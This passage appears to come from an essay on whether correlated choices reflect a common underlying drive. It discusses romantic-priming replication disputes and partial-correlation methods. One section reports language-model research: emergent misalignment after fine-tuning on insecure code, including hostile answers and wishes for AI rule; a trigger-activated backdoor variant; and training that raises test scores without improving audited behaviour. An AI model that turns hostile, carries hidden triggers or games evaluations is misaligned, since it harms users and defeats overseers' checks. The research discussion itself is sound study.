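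Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) describes cues in this literature ranging from pictures shown too briefly to notice to several minutes of imagining a romantic scene. In *Romance, risk, and replication*, Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015) analysed 15 published studies and found strong signs that researchers had selectively published positive results or selectively analysed their data to get them. They also ran eight studies of their own, and none replicated the effect.

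One of these studies, which was preregistered, tested how a romantic cue affects loss aversion. The 222 people who received the romantic cue were no less averse to losses than the 222 who received a neutral one. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. It had less chance of detecting an effect confined to men, but young men showed no sign of a larger effect.

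Jill Sundie, Kenrick and two co-authors replied that the cues had been too weak and the participants unsuitable. Some participants were as old as 60, and many of the original studies had included only heterosexual people. They also argued that romantic cues affect men and women differently and that the effects depend on details such as whether a purchase is public.

In response, Shanks and Vadillo (2019) reported in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* that excluding older and homosexual participants from two of the studies did not change the results. Only eight of the 15 original studies had screened for sexual orientation. The supposed differences between men and women came from the findings that had failed to replicate, so using those differences to excuse the failures was circular. Projects that repeated similar experiments in many laboratories, including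 one on reminders of money in 36 laboratories, had also found that results varied little from place to place.

The two sides also disagreed about the distribution of significant p-values. A real effect produces many very small p-values, while selective analysis tends to leave a cluster just below 0.05. Sundie and co-authors thought the distribution was evidence of a real effect, but Shanks and Vadillo thought it was evidence of selective analysis.

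The defence based on context has some merit. *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science* argues that the effects of such cues should vary with the people and the setting, and that a good theory could predict how. But it concedes that a failed replication is hard to interpret without such a theory. If researchers work out when a cue should have an effect only after seeing the results, they can attribute any pattern of shifts to a mating drive.

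Shanks and Vadillo defended analysing a literature that included Kim and Zauberman's finding that sexual cues make people impatient for money, so the dispute weakens that finding too. A mating drive could still exist without any of these effects, since it need not influence choices unrelated to sex.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide clearer evidence of many behaviours shifting together. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without warning them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended dangerous acts or expressed a wish for AI to rule over people. The researchers called this change *emergent misalignment*.

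Another version of the model, trained to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, gave hostile answers to unrelated questions almost exclusively when the trigger was present. This is a context-triggered change across many behaviours, which experiments with romantic cues had failed to produce reliably.

Another 2025 study, by Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI, looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They found a feature, meaning a recurring pattern of activations, that became more active after the harmful training and was also active in text by or about morally bad characters. Strengthening it through activation steering made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them in a misaligned model. Because the researchers changed a candidate for D directly, their results are much better evidence of a common cause than a set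 of correlations.

It is less clear whether this common cause is a drive. Training might have strengthened a disposition to harm people. Or the model might have one goal, to write whatever the assistant in the conversation would write, and have come to believe that this assistant is a villain. In a control experiment, Betley and co-authors used similar code but had the user ask for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the broad hostility did not appear. The model therefore responded to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, but this implication could have changed either the model's belief about the assistant or its own disposition.

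Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the trained model plainly that the assistant is honest and careful, then asking it to predict that assistant's answers and to give its own. If the model predicted harmless answers but still gave harmful ones, a mistaken belief about the assistant would be a poor explanation for the harmful ones.

Training does not always spread in this way. In May 2026, Kutasov and co-authors at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct in a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though advising is a different task from acting. Training a model on cases resembling the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

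In the one-factor model, training can change D, which affects every behaviour that loads on it, or only eᵢ, which affects one. Either change could improve the score on a single test. The training on advice may have changed something that advising and acting share, while the training on similar cases probably taught the model how to handle that kind of test. The shared cause could again be a motive or knowledge of what good conduct requires.

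### Holding beliefs and abilities constant

Researchers can check whether a rival explanation accounts for a correlation by measuring the rival and removing its contribution. If z is the measured belief or ability, the correlation that remains between reversals i and j is

rᵢⱼ.z = (rᵢⱼ − rᵢz · rⱼz) / √[(1 − rᵢz²)(1 − rⱼz²)]

In Stango and Zinman's data, the average correlation between cognitive skills and biases was −0.25. Two typical biases had a correlation of 0.13, which falls to about 0.07 after controlling for a skill that correlates at −0.25 with each. Cognitive ability could therefore explain nearly half of the link between biases, and perhaps more, because −0.25 is an average over separate skills and a combined measure might correlate more strongly with biases.

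Dean and Ortoleva's data on students allow a similar calculation for a belief. Students who thought they would do better than others on a reasoning test were less reluctant to buy lotteries (a correlation of −0.35) and to risk losses (−0.28). Holding this belief constant lowers the correlation between the two kinds of reluctance only from 0.63 to 0.59. But confidence about doing well on a reasoning test may be the wrong belief to measure. A student who suspected that the experimenters had rigged the lotteries would have been reluctant in both tasks, whatever they thought of their own reasoning.

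Controlling for the right belief would also leave some correlation if the belief were measured inaccurately. Suppose a belief causes the whole correlation of 0.42 between reversals 2 and 3 in the one-factor example. Controlling for a perfect measure of the belief would reduce the correlation to zero. If half of the variation in the measure were noise, about 0.27 would remain, and a researcher might mistake it for the effect of a drive.

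Controlling for response style requires a different method. Someone who always switches halfway down a list of choices will give related answers in every task that uses a list. Researchers could measure the same preference by how hard people work for each outcome and check whether the correlation persists.

A more convincing test would use a cue that should shift choices one way if it changes a belief and the opposite way if it arouses a drive. Suppose a threatening picture makes bad outcomes seem more likely. People choosing between a sure loss and a gamble should then gamble less, because the gamble looks worse. If the picture instead arouses dread of a sure loss, they should gamble more to escape it. The experimenters could estimate the loadings of several such choices in one group, then predict the size of each shift in a second group before that group sees the picture. They should also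 include a choice that dread of a loss should not affect, such as one between two snacks.
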